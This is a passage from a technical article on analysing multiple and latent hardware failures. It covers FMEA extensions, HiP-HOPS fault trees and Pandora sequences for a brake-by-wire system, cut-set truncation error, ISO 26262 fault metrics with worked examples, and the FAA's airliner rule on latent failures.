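*Multiple failure mode and effects analysis* (Pickard, Müller and Bertsche, 2005) proposed a way to assess the risk of multiple failures within FMEA. *Multiple failure modes analysis and weighted risk priority number evaluation in FMEA* (Xiao et al., 2011) extended this work by using minimal cut sets to decide which failures to combine and multiplying the risk priority number by a weight for the importance of the failure's cause. *An Approach for Assessing Risk of Common Cause Failures in Critical Infrastructures* (Brezhnev, 2012) gives a good reason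 to consider severity: multiple failures are infrequent, but their consequences can lead directly to an accident.

The three scores are only ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. Doubling an occurrence score, for example, does not multiply the likelihood of failure by a fixed amount. On the scale that Johnson reproduces, a failure scored 4 is 75 times as likely as one scored 2, while a failure scored 10 is 200 times as likely as one scored 5.

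The product of such scores has no clear meaning either. Suppose one failure scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, and another scores 5, 4 and 5. Both have a risk priority number of 100. If the analysts had labelled the top severity class 20 instead of 10, the order of the classes would be the same, but the first failure would have twice the risk priority number of the second, even though neither failure had changed. A weight like Xiao and colleagues' can shift the ranking towards causes that the analysts consider important, but it still multiplies the same ordinal scores.

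To find the occurrence score of a combination of failures, analysts should multiply the failures' probabilities and then look up the score, rather than multiply the individual scores. A failure that occurs in 1 in 400 cases has a score of 5. Multiplying the scores of two such failures gives 25, which is above the top of the scale. If the failures are independent, the probability of both is 1 in 160,000, which corresponds to a score of about 2.

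AutoSteve avoids this mistake because it multiplies occurrence ratios. But if engineers take the ratios from a table like Johnson's, the result is still rough, since neighbouring classes can differ by a factor of ten. A pair of failures, each at 1 in 15,000, passes the default cut-off. If an engineer puts each failure one class lower, at 1 in 150,000, their combined likelihood falls by a factor of 100 and the program drops the combination. Engineers could test for this by repeating the selection with a lower cut-off and seeing which combinations are added.

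The risk priority number can't replace the cut-off as a filter before simulation, because an analyst needs to know what a combination does before scoring its severity. Walker and colleagues avoid this problem by working backwards from a dangerous outcome.

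## Working backwards from the hazard in a brake-by-wire system

HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies) is a tool that builds fault trees automatically. Engineers name a system failure, and the program traces it back to the component failures that could cause it. Walker and colleagues use these trees to produce an FMEA that includes combinations of failures. Their case study is a simplified brake-by-wire system, in which the car's computers send braking commands to the wheels electronically.

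### From local failure logic to a table

An engineer first enters the components and their connections, then writes down how each component's output can go wrong. The cause can be a fault at an input, a failure inside the component, or some combination of these. For a pump, two of the expressions are:

- no flow out = no power OR mechanical failure OR blockage OR no flow in
- low flow out = partial blockage OR low power

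Neither expression refers to the rest of the system, so the engineer can reuse both for every similar pump. HiP-HOPS joins the expressions by matching one component's output to the next component's input. It builds a fault tree by starting at the system failure and following the connections backwards until only internal failures remain. It then simplifies the tree to its minimal cut sets, mainly by reducing "X AND X" to X and dropping any cut set that contains a smaller one.

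Walker and colleagues illustrate the last step with four failures, A to D. System failure 1 has the minimal cut sets {A} and {B, C}, and system failure 2 has {A}, {B} and {C, D}. HiP-HOPS rearranges these into a table with a column for further failures:

| Failure | Further failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | System failures 1 and 2 |
| B | None | System failure 2 |
| B | C | System failure 1 |
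| C | B | System failure 1 |
| C | D | System failure 2 |
| D | C | System failure 2 |

An ordinary FMEA would show no effect on the system for C or D. It would list B as a cause of system failure 2 only, although B is also half of a pair that causes system failure 1.

The brake system has an actuator and a rotation sensor at each wheel. A bus, which is a shared data line, connects them to two electronic control units. A comparator passes on a braking command only if both units agree. Walker and colleagues consider only failures that apply a brake permanently and lock the wheel. For one wheel, their expressions amount to this:

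- wheel locks = actuator fault OR bus fault OR wrong command from the comparator
- wrong command from the comparator = wrong output from unit 1 AND wrong output from unit 2
- wrong output from either unit = wheel sensor reads too high

A single sensor failure can cause a wrong command despite the two control units and comparator, because both units read the same sensor. The AND of two failures becomes "sensor AND sensor", which is the same as "sensor". If the sensor reads too high, a locked wheel appears to be turning normally and neither unit releases the brake. The wheel's three minimal cut sets are therefore single failures of the actuator, the bus and the sensor. Walker and colleagues note that a real car would have plausibility checks on the sensor, but they assume that some errors get past these checks.

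The simplification works only if the sensor has the same name throughout the model. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's successor to the 1981 handbook, warns that giving one component two names can make a single failure look like a double one. Two teams that each modelled one control unit could easily make this mistake.

### When the order of failures matters

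Both left wheels lock if the bus fails or if each wheel has its own actuator or sensor fault. That gives five minimal cut sets, one single failure and four pairs. But for Walker and colleagues, the danger depends on which wheel locks first:

| Left wheels that lock | Effect on the car | Criticality |
|---|---|---|
| Front only | Other systems partly compensate for the braking and turning | Not critical |
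| Front, then rear | Car may veer into oncoming traffic | Relatively critical |
| Both at once | Sudden braking and a strong turning force surprise the driver | Very critical |
| Rear, then front | Car becomes less stable, but one rear wheel still grips | Limited |

They report no simulation or road test to support these ratings, so the table is best read as engineering judgement.

AND and OR can't express the difference between the last three rows. Walker and colleagues therefore use Pandora, an extension of Boolean logic with three more operators:

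| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| X before Y | Both occur, and X occurs first |
| X simultaneous with Y | Both occur at the same moment |
| X first | X occurs, and Y occurs later or not at all |

"X AND Y" is then the same as "X before Y, OR Y before X, OR both at once". Pandora also has rules that remove impossible sequences, such as one in which X comes before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. The remaining sequences are minimal cut sequences, the ordered equivalent of minimal cut sets.

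For the front wheel to lock before the rear one, the front actuator or front sensor must fail first. The rear actuator, the rear sensor or the bus can then fail, which makes six sequences. Six more sequences lock the rear wheel first. Both wheels can lock at once in five ways: the bus fault, and the four pairs of separate faults if both happen at the same instant. The five unordered cut sets therefore give 17 sequences. Two independent faults will almost never coincide exactly, so in practice the most critical row comes from the bus fault.

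An ordinary list of minimal cut sets would omit a front actuator fault followed by a bus fault, because the bus fault is enough to lock both wheels. Pandora keeps this pair because the wheels lock one after the other and the pair has a lower rating than the bus fault alone.

Pandora counts simultaneous failures as a separate case, so two failures can occur in three relative orders, three failures in 13, and four in 75. Its operators don't represent how much time passes between failures. If the rear wheel locks half a second after the front one, the driver may lose control. If it locks an hour later, the car may already be parked, but both cases have the same sequence and rating.

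### Where the combinations come back

The four failures A to D form 15 possible combinations. Working backwards produces only four of them, and each of the others either contains one of these four or does no harm. Walker and colleagues say that HiP-HOPS typically takes only seconds to analyse a system with hundreds of components, once the engineers have written the failure logic.

The length of the list depends on how the tree combines failures. An OR gate adds the numbers of cut sets from its branches, while an AND gate multiplies them. Suppose a system fails only when all three of its redundant channels fail, and each channel can fail in 20 ways. The system then has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 minimal cut sets. An analyst working forwards from the same 60 failure modes would have to consider 34,220 triples, so working backwards removes only about three quarters of them. HiP-HOPS lists each cut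 set once under every member, which would make a table of 24,000 rows. A fourth such channel would raise the number of cut sets to 160,000.

All 8,000 combinations matter, because each would bring the system down. In their survey *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga describe the same growth in systems that fail when a certain number of identical parts have failed. Every selection of that many parts is a separate cut set, so a system of 20 parts that fails when any 10 have failed has 184,756 cut sets.

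Instead of writing out the list, a computer can convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, which considers one failure at a time and merges branches that continue in the same way. For the three channels, a diagram with 60 decision points represents all 8,000 sets and gives the exact probability of system failure. According to Ruijters and Stoelinga, the conversion can still grow exponentially in the worst case, and the diagram's size depends heavily on the order of the failures. The diagram also doesn't help an engineer who wants to go through the combinations one by one.

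### Cutting the list short

Analysts often truncate the list of minimal cut sets by order, for example by ignoring sets of four or more failures, or by probability. Ruijters and Stoelinga think finding only the small sets is often sufficient, because it is unlikely that many components will fail together.

Stamatelatos and colleagues give a version of each rule for building the tree. Analysts can stop developing an AND gate with four or more inputs if smaller combinations exist elsewhere in the tree and the inputs share no hardware. They can also stop developing an input to an OR gate if it is clearly much less likely than the others. The condition about shared hardware matters because two inputs in the brake system turned out to be the same sensor, which the analysts could discover only by tracing both down the tree.

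AutoSteve's cut-off for the lighting circuit removed combinations before the program had worked out their effects. In a fault tree, every set below the cut-off would cause the hazard, so analysts can estimate how much probability they have lost. Butler and Martensen (1989), in *The Fault-Tree Compiler (FTC)*, describe a NASA program that guarantees a limit on this loss. It checks combinations in increasing order of size and stops when the remaining ones could not noticeably change the answer, even if all of them caused the hazard.

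If each of the 60 failure modes in the three channels has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance of system failure is about 8 in a million. The 487,635 combinations of four failures could contribute at most 0.5 in a million, or 6% of the total. Combinations of five or more could contribute less than 0.1%. An analyst who wants two correct digits can therefore ignore combinations above order four. Kervegant, Limnios and colleagues (1992) also developed an upper bound on the error from truncating by order.

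Choi and Cho, in *Evaluation of Truncation Error in Minimal Cut Set-Based Fault Tree Analysis*, measured the effect of a probability cut-off on a tree with 677 basic events:

| Cut-off | Cut sets kept | Calculated probability of system failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^8 | 230 | 0.00024164 |
| 1 in 10^10 | 2,245 | 0.00024407 |
| 1 in 10^12 | 12,201 | 0.00024420 |
| 1 in 10^15 | 103,170 | 0.00024420 |

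The 230 most likely sets account for about 99% of the probability calculated from the 103,170, so even a severe cut-off changes the overall figure very little.

Truncating the list distorts estimates of each component's importance more. One common measure of importance is the factor by which the probability of system failure rises when a given failure is assumed to have happened. For one basic event with a probability of 0.00034, Choi and Cho calculated a factor of 8.5 from the truncated list and 11.1 after correcting for the missing sets.

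The sets missing from the list were unlikely partly because this failure was unlikely. Take a set with a probability of 9 in a billion, just below the cut-off. If it includes this failure and the failure has already happened, the probability of the rest of the set is 9 in a billion divided by 0.00034, or about 1 in 38,000. That is roughly a tenth of the system's total failure probability. An operator who has found a broken part and wants to know whether the plant can keep running needs this factor, but should not take it from a list that was truncated on the assumption that the part was reliable.

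In *Development of measures to estimate truncation error in fault tree analysis*, Jung, Yang and Ha (2005) say that truncation error has been "of great concern" for large fault trees of nuclear plants. They built estimates of it into their software. In *Method for Setting up the Truncation Limit of Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, Čepin proposes a stricter way to set the cut-off, which in some examples reduced the relative errors by more than a factor of ten. A simpler precaution is to recalculate the tree with the broken part's probability set to 1 before applying any cut-off.

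### Small groups instead of one large tree

In the doctoral thesis *Failure Mode Modular De-Composition* (University of Brighton), Clark (2013) keeps the forward direction of FMEA but applies it to small groups of components. The analyst works out how each failure affects the group and collects the results into a short list of symptoms. The analyst then treats the group as a single component, with those symptoms as its failure modes, and can combine it with others into a larger group. Clark handles software functions the same way.

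Clark applies the method to double failures in a circuit for a Pt100, a platinum sensor whose resistance changes with temperature. The circuit has three resistors, and each can fail open or short. The six failure modes form 12 possible pairs. Clark works through all of them, so this analysis needs no pruning rule. At the next level up, the analyst deals with the circuit's symptoms instead of its resistors.

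Grouping components can greatly reduce the number of failure pairs to examine. For example, 243 components with two failure modes each form 117,612 possible pairs. If the analyst arranges the components in groups of three, then combines those groups in threes until one remains, there are 121 groups. If each group has two symptoms, the analyst examines 12 pairs per group, or 1,452 in total.

This reduction depends on keeping the groups small. Walker and colleagues point out that combinations would still cause difficulties at each level of an earlier hierarchical method. A group of 20 components with two failure modes each already has 760 possible pairs.

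Passing up only symptoms can also lose information. A failure that does nothing alone, such as the stuck fifth valve in the fuel system, may produce no symptom, so nobody will combine it with a failure in another group unless the analyst passes it up anyway. Two groups may also depend on the same part. If two brake control units read the same wheel sensor and an analyst grouped each unit with that sensor, both groups would have the symptom "wrong output". At the next level, a wrong command would seem to need two failures, although one faulty sensor can cause both wrong outputs. HiP-HOPS avoids this error by keeping the name of each original failure all the way up the tree.

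Butler and Martensen give an example that shows how much such a loss can matter. An aircraft control surface has three channels, any one of which can move it if the other two have been switched off. Four computers send commands to the channels, and a channel fails if it loses three of the four. Butler and Martensen analyse a channel in a separate tree and enter only its failure probability into the main tree, once for each channel. This saves a lot of work because the program needs to check only 316 combinations in three small trees.

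But the main tree treats the three channels as independent, even though the same four computers serve all of them. If three computers fail, all three channels fail together. At the example's failure rates, the chance of this on a one-hour flight is about 4 in a trillion, while the main tree gives about 1.8 in a trillion for all causes combined. The true figure is therefore more than three times the tree's. The program's guaranteed limit on truncation error does not cover the difference, because the proof of that limit assumes that the failures are independent.

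Stamatelatos and colleagues call calculated probabilities of 1 in a billion or lower "fictitious". They say such figures generally show only that the analysts have missed the more likely ways the system can fail.

### Hazards and causes that nobody wrote down

HiP-HOPS traces only the system failures that engineers specify. In the brake study, Walker and colleagues specify the locking of the two left wheels. Their table therefore gives a bus fault the same effect as both left wheels locking at once, with a strong turning force. But they also say that a bus fault locks all four wheels, which would make the car slide and stop responding to the steering, without pulling it to one side in the same way. They say that engineers could extend the analysis to three or four wheels, but engineers would have to think of each case themselves.

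The program's results also depend on the failure logic that engineers enter. The brake model includes two control units and a comparator but gives none of them an internal failure, so no cut set can contain faults in both units or a shared software error. Walker and colleagues simplified the model to keep the example short. In a real project, the same omission would be hard to notice because the program would still produce a table that looks complete.

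Some omissions are deliberate. Stamatelatos and colleagues list ground rules that include leaving out conditions outside a component's design limits, unforeseen operator actions and, usually, faults in wiring and pipes. They advise checking whether each rule suits the problem. The rule about design limits can remove pairs in which one failure causes another. For example, if a cooling fan stops and a control unit overheats, the unit fails under conditions outside its design limits, which the tree excludes.

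Ruijters and Stoelinga explain that if a fault tree leaves out a common cause, no automated method can find it from the tree alone. Experts can search the cut sets for members that share a weakness, but they will not see any set that truncation has already removed. It therefore makes sense to look for common causes before truncating by probability.

*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) still lists unexpected interactions between components among the things FMEA often misses. HiP-HOPS can reveal an interaction that surprises the engineers, as with the shared wheel sensor, but only if it follows from connections and expressions they entered.

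## How ISO 26262 treats double and latent faults

HiP-HOPS can trace a hazard back to combinations of any number of faults, but engineers who follow ISO 26262 can usually stop at two. Part 5 of the standard (ISO, 2018) contains the rules for electronic hardware, including numerical targets for how well a design copes with random hardware faults. The calculations cover faults that are dangerous alone or in pairs.

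Engineers do these calculations for each safety goal, a top-level requirement such as "the steering must not move without a command". Each goal has an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most stringent.

### Six classes of fault

A control unit for electric power steering might store the maximum current for the steering motor in its memory, where a wrong value could turn the wheels without a command. An error-correcting code protects the memory. The unit stores a few extra bits with each word of data, and a circuit uses them to correct one wrong bit or detect two. This circuit is a safety mechanism. Each time the car starts, a test feeds the circuit a deliberately wrong word to check whether it still works.

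ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), a volume of guidelines, divides random hardware faults into six classes. In the steering unit they could look like this:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Does not noticeably raise the chance of violating the safety goal | A stuck bit in a part of the memory that nothing uses |
| Single-point | Violates the goal by itself, in an element with no safety mechanism | A fault in the memory's control logic, which the code does not protect |
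| Residual | Violates the goal by itself because it escapes the element's safety mechanism | Three wrong bits in one word, which the circuit mistakes for one |
| Detected dual-point | Needs a second fault to do harm, and a safety mechanism finds it in time | A stuck bit that the circuit corrects and reports |
| Perceived dual-point | Needs a second fault to do harm, and the driver notices it in time | A fault that disables the circuit and also makes the steering assistance lag |
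| Latent dual-point | Needs a second fault to do harm, and nobody notices it | A fault that disables the circuit in a way the start-up test misses |

"In time" means within the multiple-point fault detection interval. According to *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chip maker Microchip, a multiple-point fault is latent if no safety mechanism detects it and the driver doesn't notice it within that interval. If a test runs at every start, the interval is about one drive. The flat spare tyre would be latent by this definition unless the driver checked it before each trip.

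A fault can also become latent because the system doesn't monitor the output that would report it. Grosse, Hampton and colleagues, in *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, analysed an error-correcting circuit with one output that reports single errors, which the circuit can correct, and another that reports double errors, which it can't. Some of the circuit's logic serves only to produce these outputs. Monitoring only the double-error output could reveal 40% of the multiple-point faults in that logic, while monitoring both could reveal 89.5%.

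### The limit of two faults

The start-up test can also fail. This is dangerous only if the correcting circuit then fails and the memory fails after it, which is a combination of order three. ISO 26262 lets engineers leave hardware out of the metric calculations if its faults matter only in combinations of more than two faults, unless the technical safety concept (the document that explains how the design achieves safety) shows the hardware to be relevant. Otherwise, engineers can treat a fault in the test much like a safe fault.

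A second rule shortens the list of pairs. According to a note in *ISO 26262 Definitions*, from the engineering software maker Ansys, the standard addresses at least the double failures in which one fault affects a safety-related element and the other affects that element's own safety mechanism. If 500 elements have one mechanism each, and every part has one failure mode, this covers 500 of the 499,500 possible pairs. The remaining pairs include two failed sensors whose readings the car needs for the same decision. Engineers would have to identify such a pair another way, for example with a fault tree.

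The limit of two suits a design in which each element has a safety mechanism and each mechanism is tested. It works less well for a system with three redundant channels, where every dangerous combination has at least three members. The safety concept then depends on the channels, so engineers should invoke the exception and include the triples. But they can do this only if they already know that the triples matter. An analyst who accepted the "negligible" rating for the fuel system's fifth valve would see no reason to invoke the exception.

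ISO 26262 applies the same metric requirements and targets to systems that can safely switch off and to systems whose loss is itself dangerous, such as BMW's automated driving system. A system that has to keep working is more likely to have a second backup, whose failure matters only in combinations of three faults.

### Three metrics and their targets

Engineers measure hardware failure rates in FIT ("failures in time"), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours. From these rates they calculate two percentages:

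- single-point fault metric = 1 − (single-point rate + residual rate) / total rate
- latent fault metric = 1 − latent rate / (total rate − single-point rate − residual rate)

The single-point fault metric is the share of the failure rate that can't violate the safety goal by itself. The latent fault metric is the fraction of that share that is either safe or noticed in time.

The third metric, the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), is an absolute rate. It estimates how many times per hour, on average over the car's life, random faults would violate the safety goal. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics According to ISO* (2016) lists the PMHF limits below for the first edition of the standard. The other targets come from the 2018 edition.

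| Metric | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| PMHF | below 100 FIT | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |

ASIL A has no targets. The single-point target is a requirement at ASIL C and D and a recommendation at B. The latent target is a requirement only at D and a recommendation at B and C. ISO marks a recommendation by putting the level in brackets, so a summary that reproduces the table without the brackets makes the treatment of latent faults look stricter than it is.

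Manufacturers also have some freedom in how they meet the targets. They can derive the two percentages from a similar design they already trust, and if they miss a target, they can submit an argument that the design is safe anyway. Instead of calculating the PMHF, they can evaluate each hardware part separately, including its role in "plausible" double failures.

### A worked example

Suppose the steering unit's memory has a failure rate of 100 FIT, all of it potentially dangerous, and the error-correcting circuit covers 99% of that. The circuit has a failure rate of 50 FIT, and the start-up test reveals 90% of the circuit's faults.

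| | Total rate | Residual | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 100 FIT | 1 FIT | 0 |
| Correcting circuit | 50 FIT | 0 | 5 FIT |
| Both | 150 FIT | 1 FIT | 5 FIT |

The single-point metric is 1 − 1/150 = 99.3%, and the latent metric is 1 − 5/149 = 96.6%. Both meet the ASIL D targets.

The memory's entry in the latent column is zero on the assumption that the circuit reports every fault it corrects. If it corrected faults without reporting them, the memory's other 99 FIT would also be latent. The latent metric would then be 1 − 104/149, or about 30%, half the target for ASIL B.

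For the PMHF, take a car that runs for 10,000 hours in its life, close to the 9,500 that *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques* gives as typical. The 1 FIT of residual faults adds 1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The latent pair takes three steps:

1. The chance that the circuit has a latent fault by the end of the car's life is 5 × 10⁻⁹ × 10,000, or 1 in 20,000.
2. The chance grows steadily from zero, so its average over the car's life is half that, 1 in 40,000.
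3. The memory has faults that the circuit should catch at a rate of 99 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Multiplying this by 1 in 40,000 gives about 2.5 × 10⁻¹² per hour.

The residual faults therefore contribute 400 times as much as the latent pair. Together they come to about 1 FIT, a tenth of the ASIL D limit.

The calculation counts only the case where the circuit fails first, because if the memory fails first, the circuit is still working and detects the fault. The 45 FIT of circuit faults that the test reveals add almost nothing. With an hour between starts, such a fault lasts half an hour on average, and a memory fault combined with one of these circuit faults contributes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ per hour.

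The same arithmetic supports considering at most two faults, at least for this design. If the start-up test has a failure rate of 10 FIT and nothing checks it, the triple failure of test, circuit and memory adds about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ per hour. The already negligible rate for the latent pair is over 3,000 times higher.

The result depends far more on the estimate of 99% coverage. If the true figure is 98%, the residual rate doubles to 2 FIT and the single-point metric falls to 98.7%, which misses the ASIL D target. ISO requires a proper rationale for each claimed coverage and provides an annex of typical values as a starting point. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques* uses that annex in its steering example, taking 90% coverage for a check on the motor current. The driver chip covered by this check has a dangerous failure rate of 28 FIT, so the undetected 10% is 2.8 FIT, more than a quarter of the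 ASIL D budget for the whole system.

Grosse and colleagues raised the estimated single-point metric of a small memory buffer from 85.35% to 90.60%, enough for ASIL B, by analysing its faults more closely, without changing the hardware. The buffer holds 16 words of 32 bits and has an error-correcting code. They first assumed that every fault in the part of the decoder that handles the data was dangerous and that no safety mechanism covered it. The closer analysis found that only about half of those faults could violate a safety goal, and that existing mechanisms covered 37% of the dangerous ones.

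### What the percentages hide

The latent fault metric adds up failure rates without recording which other faults each latent fault could combine with. Suppose a system has two elements, with failure rates of 190 FIT and 10 FIT. Each has its own safety mechanism, which has a failure rate of 50 FIT and covers 99% of the element's faults. The start-up tests reveal every fault in one mechanism but miss 10 FIT of faults in the other.

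| Mechanism with latent faults | Latent fault metric | Contribution of the latent pair |
|---|---|---|
| The one guarding the 190 FIT element | 96.6% | about 9.4 × 10⁻¹² per hour |
| The one guarding the 10 FIT element | 96.6% | about 5 × 10⁻¹³ per hour |

The first design is 19 times as likely to suffer the double failure, but the latent metric is the same for both. The PMHF differs between them because the engineer multiplies the failure rates of the two members of each pair. The engineer then adds the results for all the pairs and all the residual faults into one total, so a pair that is relatively likely to fail can go unnoticed if the rest of the system contributes little enough to keep the total under the target.

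Adding rates also gives the most weight to the parts that fail most often. A manufacturer can set a separate target for each kind of part, as long as the average of the targets, weighted by failure rate, meets the target for the whole system. Suppose connectors account for 900 FIT with a single-point metric of 99.9%, and a processor for 100 FIT with 91%. The weighted average is 99.01%, so the system meets the ASIL D target even though 9% of the processor's faults are dangerous by themselves. ISO warns of this effect, giving wires, fuses and connectors as examples, and suggests setting a suitable target for each kind of hardware. It also asks reviewers to check that nobody has raised the figure by including hardware with no potential for single-point or residual faults.

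Sometimes the effect appears without anyone trying to improve the figure. Grosse and colleagues recalculated the metrics for a buffer of 1,024 words instead of 16:

| | 16 words | 1,024 words |
|---|---|---|
| Possible faults in the protected memory | 9,752 | 613,054 |
| Possible faults in the unprotected control logic | 658 | 17,466 |
| Single-point fault metric | 90.60% | 97.17% |
| Latent fault metric | 76.62% | 87.45% |

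The larger buffer meets the targets for ASIL C, while the smaller one meets only those for ASIL B. But the larger buffer has about 27 times as many possible faults in unprotected logic. The percentages improve because the amount of protected memory increases by an even larger factor. An absolute rate such as the PMHF would get worse, which is a good reason to require both percentages and absolute rates.

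### When one cause produces both faults

The calculations for pairs so far assume that the two faults are independent. Suppose 1% of the correcting circuit's failure rate comes from events that also corrupt the memory, such as a voltage spike on a shared supply. These events would violate the safety goal at a rate of 0.5 FIT, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

| Source | Contribution per hour |
|---|---|
| Residual faults | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
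| Common cause | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Independent latent pair | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² |

The common cause contributes 200 times as much as the independent pair. The total is 1.5 FIT, well below the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT, but a real system has many such elements. The common cause reduces the number of elements like this memory that a system can contain within the limit from nine to six. If engineers counted the 0.5 FIT together with the residual faults, the single-point metric would drop from 99.3% to 99.0%, the minimum for ASIL D.

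ISO defines multiple-point faults as independent of each other, so faults with a shared cause don't fit any of the dual-point classes. Engineers deal with them through a separate dependent failure analysis, covered in a chapter of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018).

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), the standard's vocabulary, distinguishes two kinds of dependent failure: common cause failures and cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes another to fail. If a common cause makes several elements fail in the same manner, the result is a common mode failure, which is particularly hard to detect by comparing the elements. ISO's example is a pair of temperature sensors in a system that switches to a safe state if their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift by 20 °C in the same direction, the difference between their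 readings doesn't change, so the drift doesn't trigger the safe state.

The design determines how similar the two failures must be. Some control units run the same program on two processors and compare the outputs at every clock cycle, so a shared disturbance goes undetected only if both processors make exactly the same mistake. The two failures in the steering memory need not be alike, because a disturbance would only have to corrupt the data and disable the correcting circuit.

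For this analysis, engineers look for anything that could affect more than one of the elements they have assumed to be independent. They commonly use checklists of typical shared causes, such as a power supply, a clock signal, heat, or a batch of identical parts. A non-binding annex to Part 9 provides a framework for identifying dependent failures. For each shared cause they find, the engineers change the design or argue that the existing protection is enough.

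A checklist is sensible because it draws on experience from earlier failures and saves engineers from examining every combination. It works least well for new designs, whose shared causes may not be on any list. The entry "shared power supply" would probably lead an engineer to the voltage spike. The circuit that Grosse and colleagues studied has a less obvious weakness, an input signal that switches off both error correction and error reporting. If that signal sticks in that state, the circuit stops correcting errors without producing the reports that would reveal the problem.

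This analysis usually produces an argument that a shared cause is acceptable, not a failure rate. The 0.5 FIT in the example might therefore never enter the PMHF, although it is the second-largest contribution. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques* cites evidence that analysts tend to believe events are independent once they have drawn them separately in a fault tree, even where observation would show a correlation. An engineer could guard against this by adding an assumed common cause of 1% or more to the calculation for each pair and checking whether the system still meets its target.

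ISO 26262 also lets manufacturers develop each of two redundant elements to a lower ASIL if both protect the same safety goal and they are sufficiently independent. The lower ASIL doesn't relax the targets for random hardware failures, but it can relax other requirements. If the analysis misses a shared cause, that cause could then affect two elements, each developed less carefully than a single element would have been.

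### Faults that have no failure rate

All three metrics cover only random faults in electrical and electronic hardware. For parts that are partly mechanical, such as relays, engineers count only the electrical failure modes. The metrics would therefore not include the combination of a leaking brake hose and a failed brake controller.

Design faults don't appear either. Microchip calls them systematic failures and notes that ordinary redundancy can't prevent them, because both copies go wrong in the same way. If a programming error kept the start-up test from ever reporting a fault, all 50 FIT of the circuit's faults would be latent. A correct calculation would then give a latent metric of 66%, but engineers who didn't know about the error would still report 96.6%.

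ISO 26262 addresses systematic faults mainly through rules for how manufacturers specify, review and test their work, which makes sense because nobody can look up a failure rate for a programming error. For the same reason, a camera system that misses pedestrians because its training data contained too few night scenes adds nothing to the PMHF, and its hardware may be working perfectly. Other standards cover machine-learned functions.

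### The airliner rule on latent failures

The FAA limits individual pairs of failures. Its rule for airliners took effect in September 2024 and applies to manufacturers seeking approval for new designs. The FAA explains the rule in *System Safety Assessments* (2024) and gives accidents and incidents as the reason for it. Before the rule, FAA regulations did not prevent the approval of an aircraft with a latent failure that could cause a catastrophe in combination with one other failure.

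The new paragraph, 25.1309(b)(5), covers every catastrophic condition that results from two failures if either could stay latent for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show three things:

1. It is impractical to add further fault tolerance.
2. If any one of the latent failures has already happened, the average probability of a catastrophe from all the further failures that could then complete a pair is "remote".
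3. For each failure that could complete a pair, the probabilities of all the latent failures it could combine with add up to no more than 1/1000.

The third condition is stricter than a limit of 1/1000 on each latent failure because it applies to the sum of their probabilities. For example, if four latent failures could each combine with the same engine fault, their probabilities must add up to no more than 1/1000.

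"Remote" means the condition is not expected in the life of any one aircraft but may occur several times across many aircraft. Engineers usually interpret this as a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The pair must also meet the general requirement that catastrophes be "extremely improbable", usually interpreted as about 1 in a billion per flight hour.

An example with one part shows the difference from the car metrics. Suppose a backup relay fails unnoticed at a rate of 1,000 FIT, nobody tests it for 10,000 hours, and its failure is dangerous only together with a fault that occurs at 10 FIT.

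| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Latent fault metric, if the system's total is 12,000 FIT and nothing else is latent | About 91.7%; meets the ASIL D target |
| Contribution to the PMHF | 0.05 FIT; 0.5% of the ASIL D limit |
| "Extremely improbable" requirement for airliners | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour; passes |
| 1/1000 limit for airliners | 1 in 100 by the end of the period; fails |

In a car, the relay would hardly affect the calculations. In an airliner, if the two faults together would be catastrophic, the manufacturer would have to schedule a check about every 1,000 hours or change the design. The overall probability is low only because the second fault is rare. If the engineers have underestimated how often that fault occurs, up to one aircraft in a hundred has lost its backup by the end of the period. The separate limits prevent a manufacturer from relying on one very reliable part while the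 other may have been broken for years.

Aircraft and cars also differ in maintenance. The FAA now requires manufacturers to establish the checks needed to prevent these failure conditions, and to list those checks among the aircraft's mandatory limitations. Car makers can't count on owners to carry out checks at fixed intervals, so they rely heavily on automatic tests at start-up.

In the airliner rule, (b)(5) is also limited to pairs, but the preceding paragraph, (b)(4), applies to any latent failure that could lead to a hazardous or catastrophic condition in combination with "one or more" others. Manufacturers must eliminate such failures as far as practical, or else minimise the time they stay hidden. A latent failure is exempt if the system would still meet the normal safety requirements with that failure already present, including the requirement that no single failure cause a catastrophe.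 Many triples would qualify, because two more failures would still have to occur. But the manufacturer has to check that those two are unlikely enough, whereas the ISO rule drops the triple because it involves three faults.

When an aircraft relies on its flight controls to prevent flutter, a violent vibration that can destroy a wing or tail, the FAA requires the manufacturer to consider certain combinations of failures, regardless of their joint probability. These are any double hydraulic failure, any double electrical failure, and any single failure together with a probable hydraulic or electrical failure.

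The FAA also requires manufacturers to evaluate systems in relation to each other, which the analysis of the car lighting circuit did not do. But (b)(5) applies only to pairs that somebody has found, for example from a list of minimal cut sets, and the 1/1000 limit does not cover a single event that causes both failures at once.

### The third edition

ISO is revising the standard. In a January 2024 blog post, *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*, the safety certification company UL said not to expect the third edition before 2027 and listed artificial intelligence among the topics for updates. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* is now a draft international standard. Its twelve-week ballot has a start date of 14 October 2026 and would run into January 2027. The draft of Part 8, on supporting processes, has the same ballot date. The comment period on a working draft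 of Part 1, the vocabulary that defines the fault classes, closed in March 2026.

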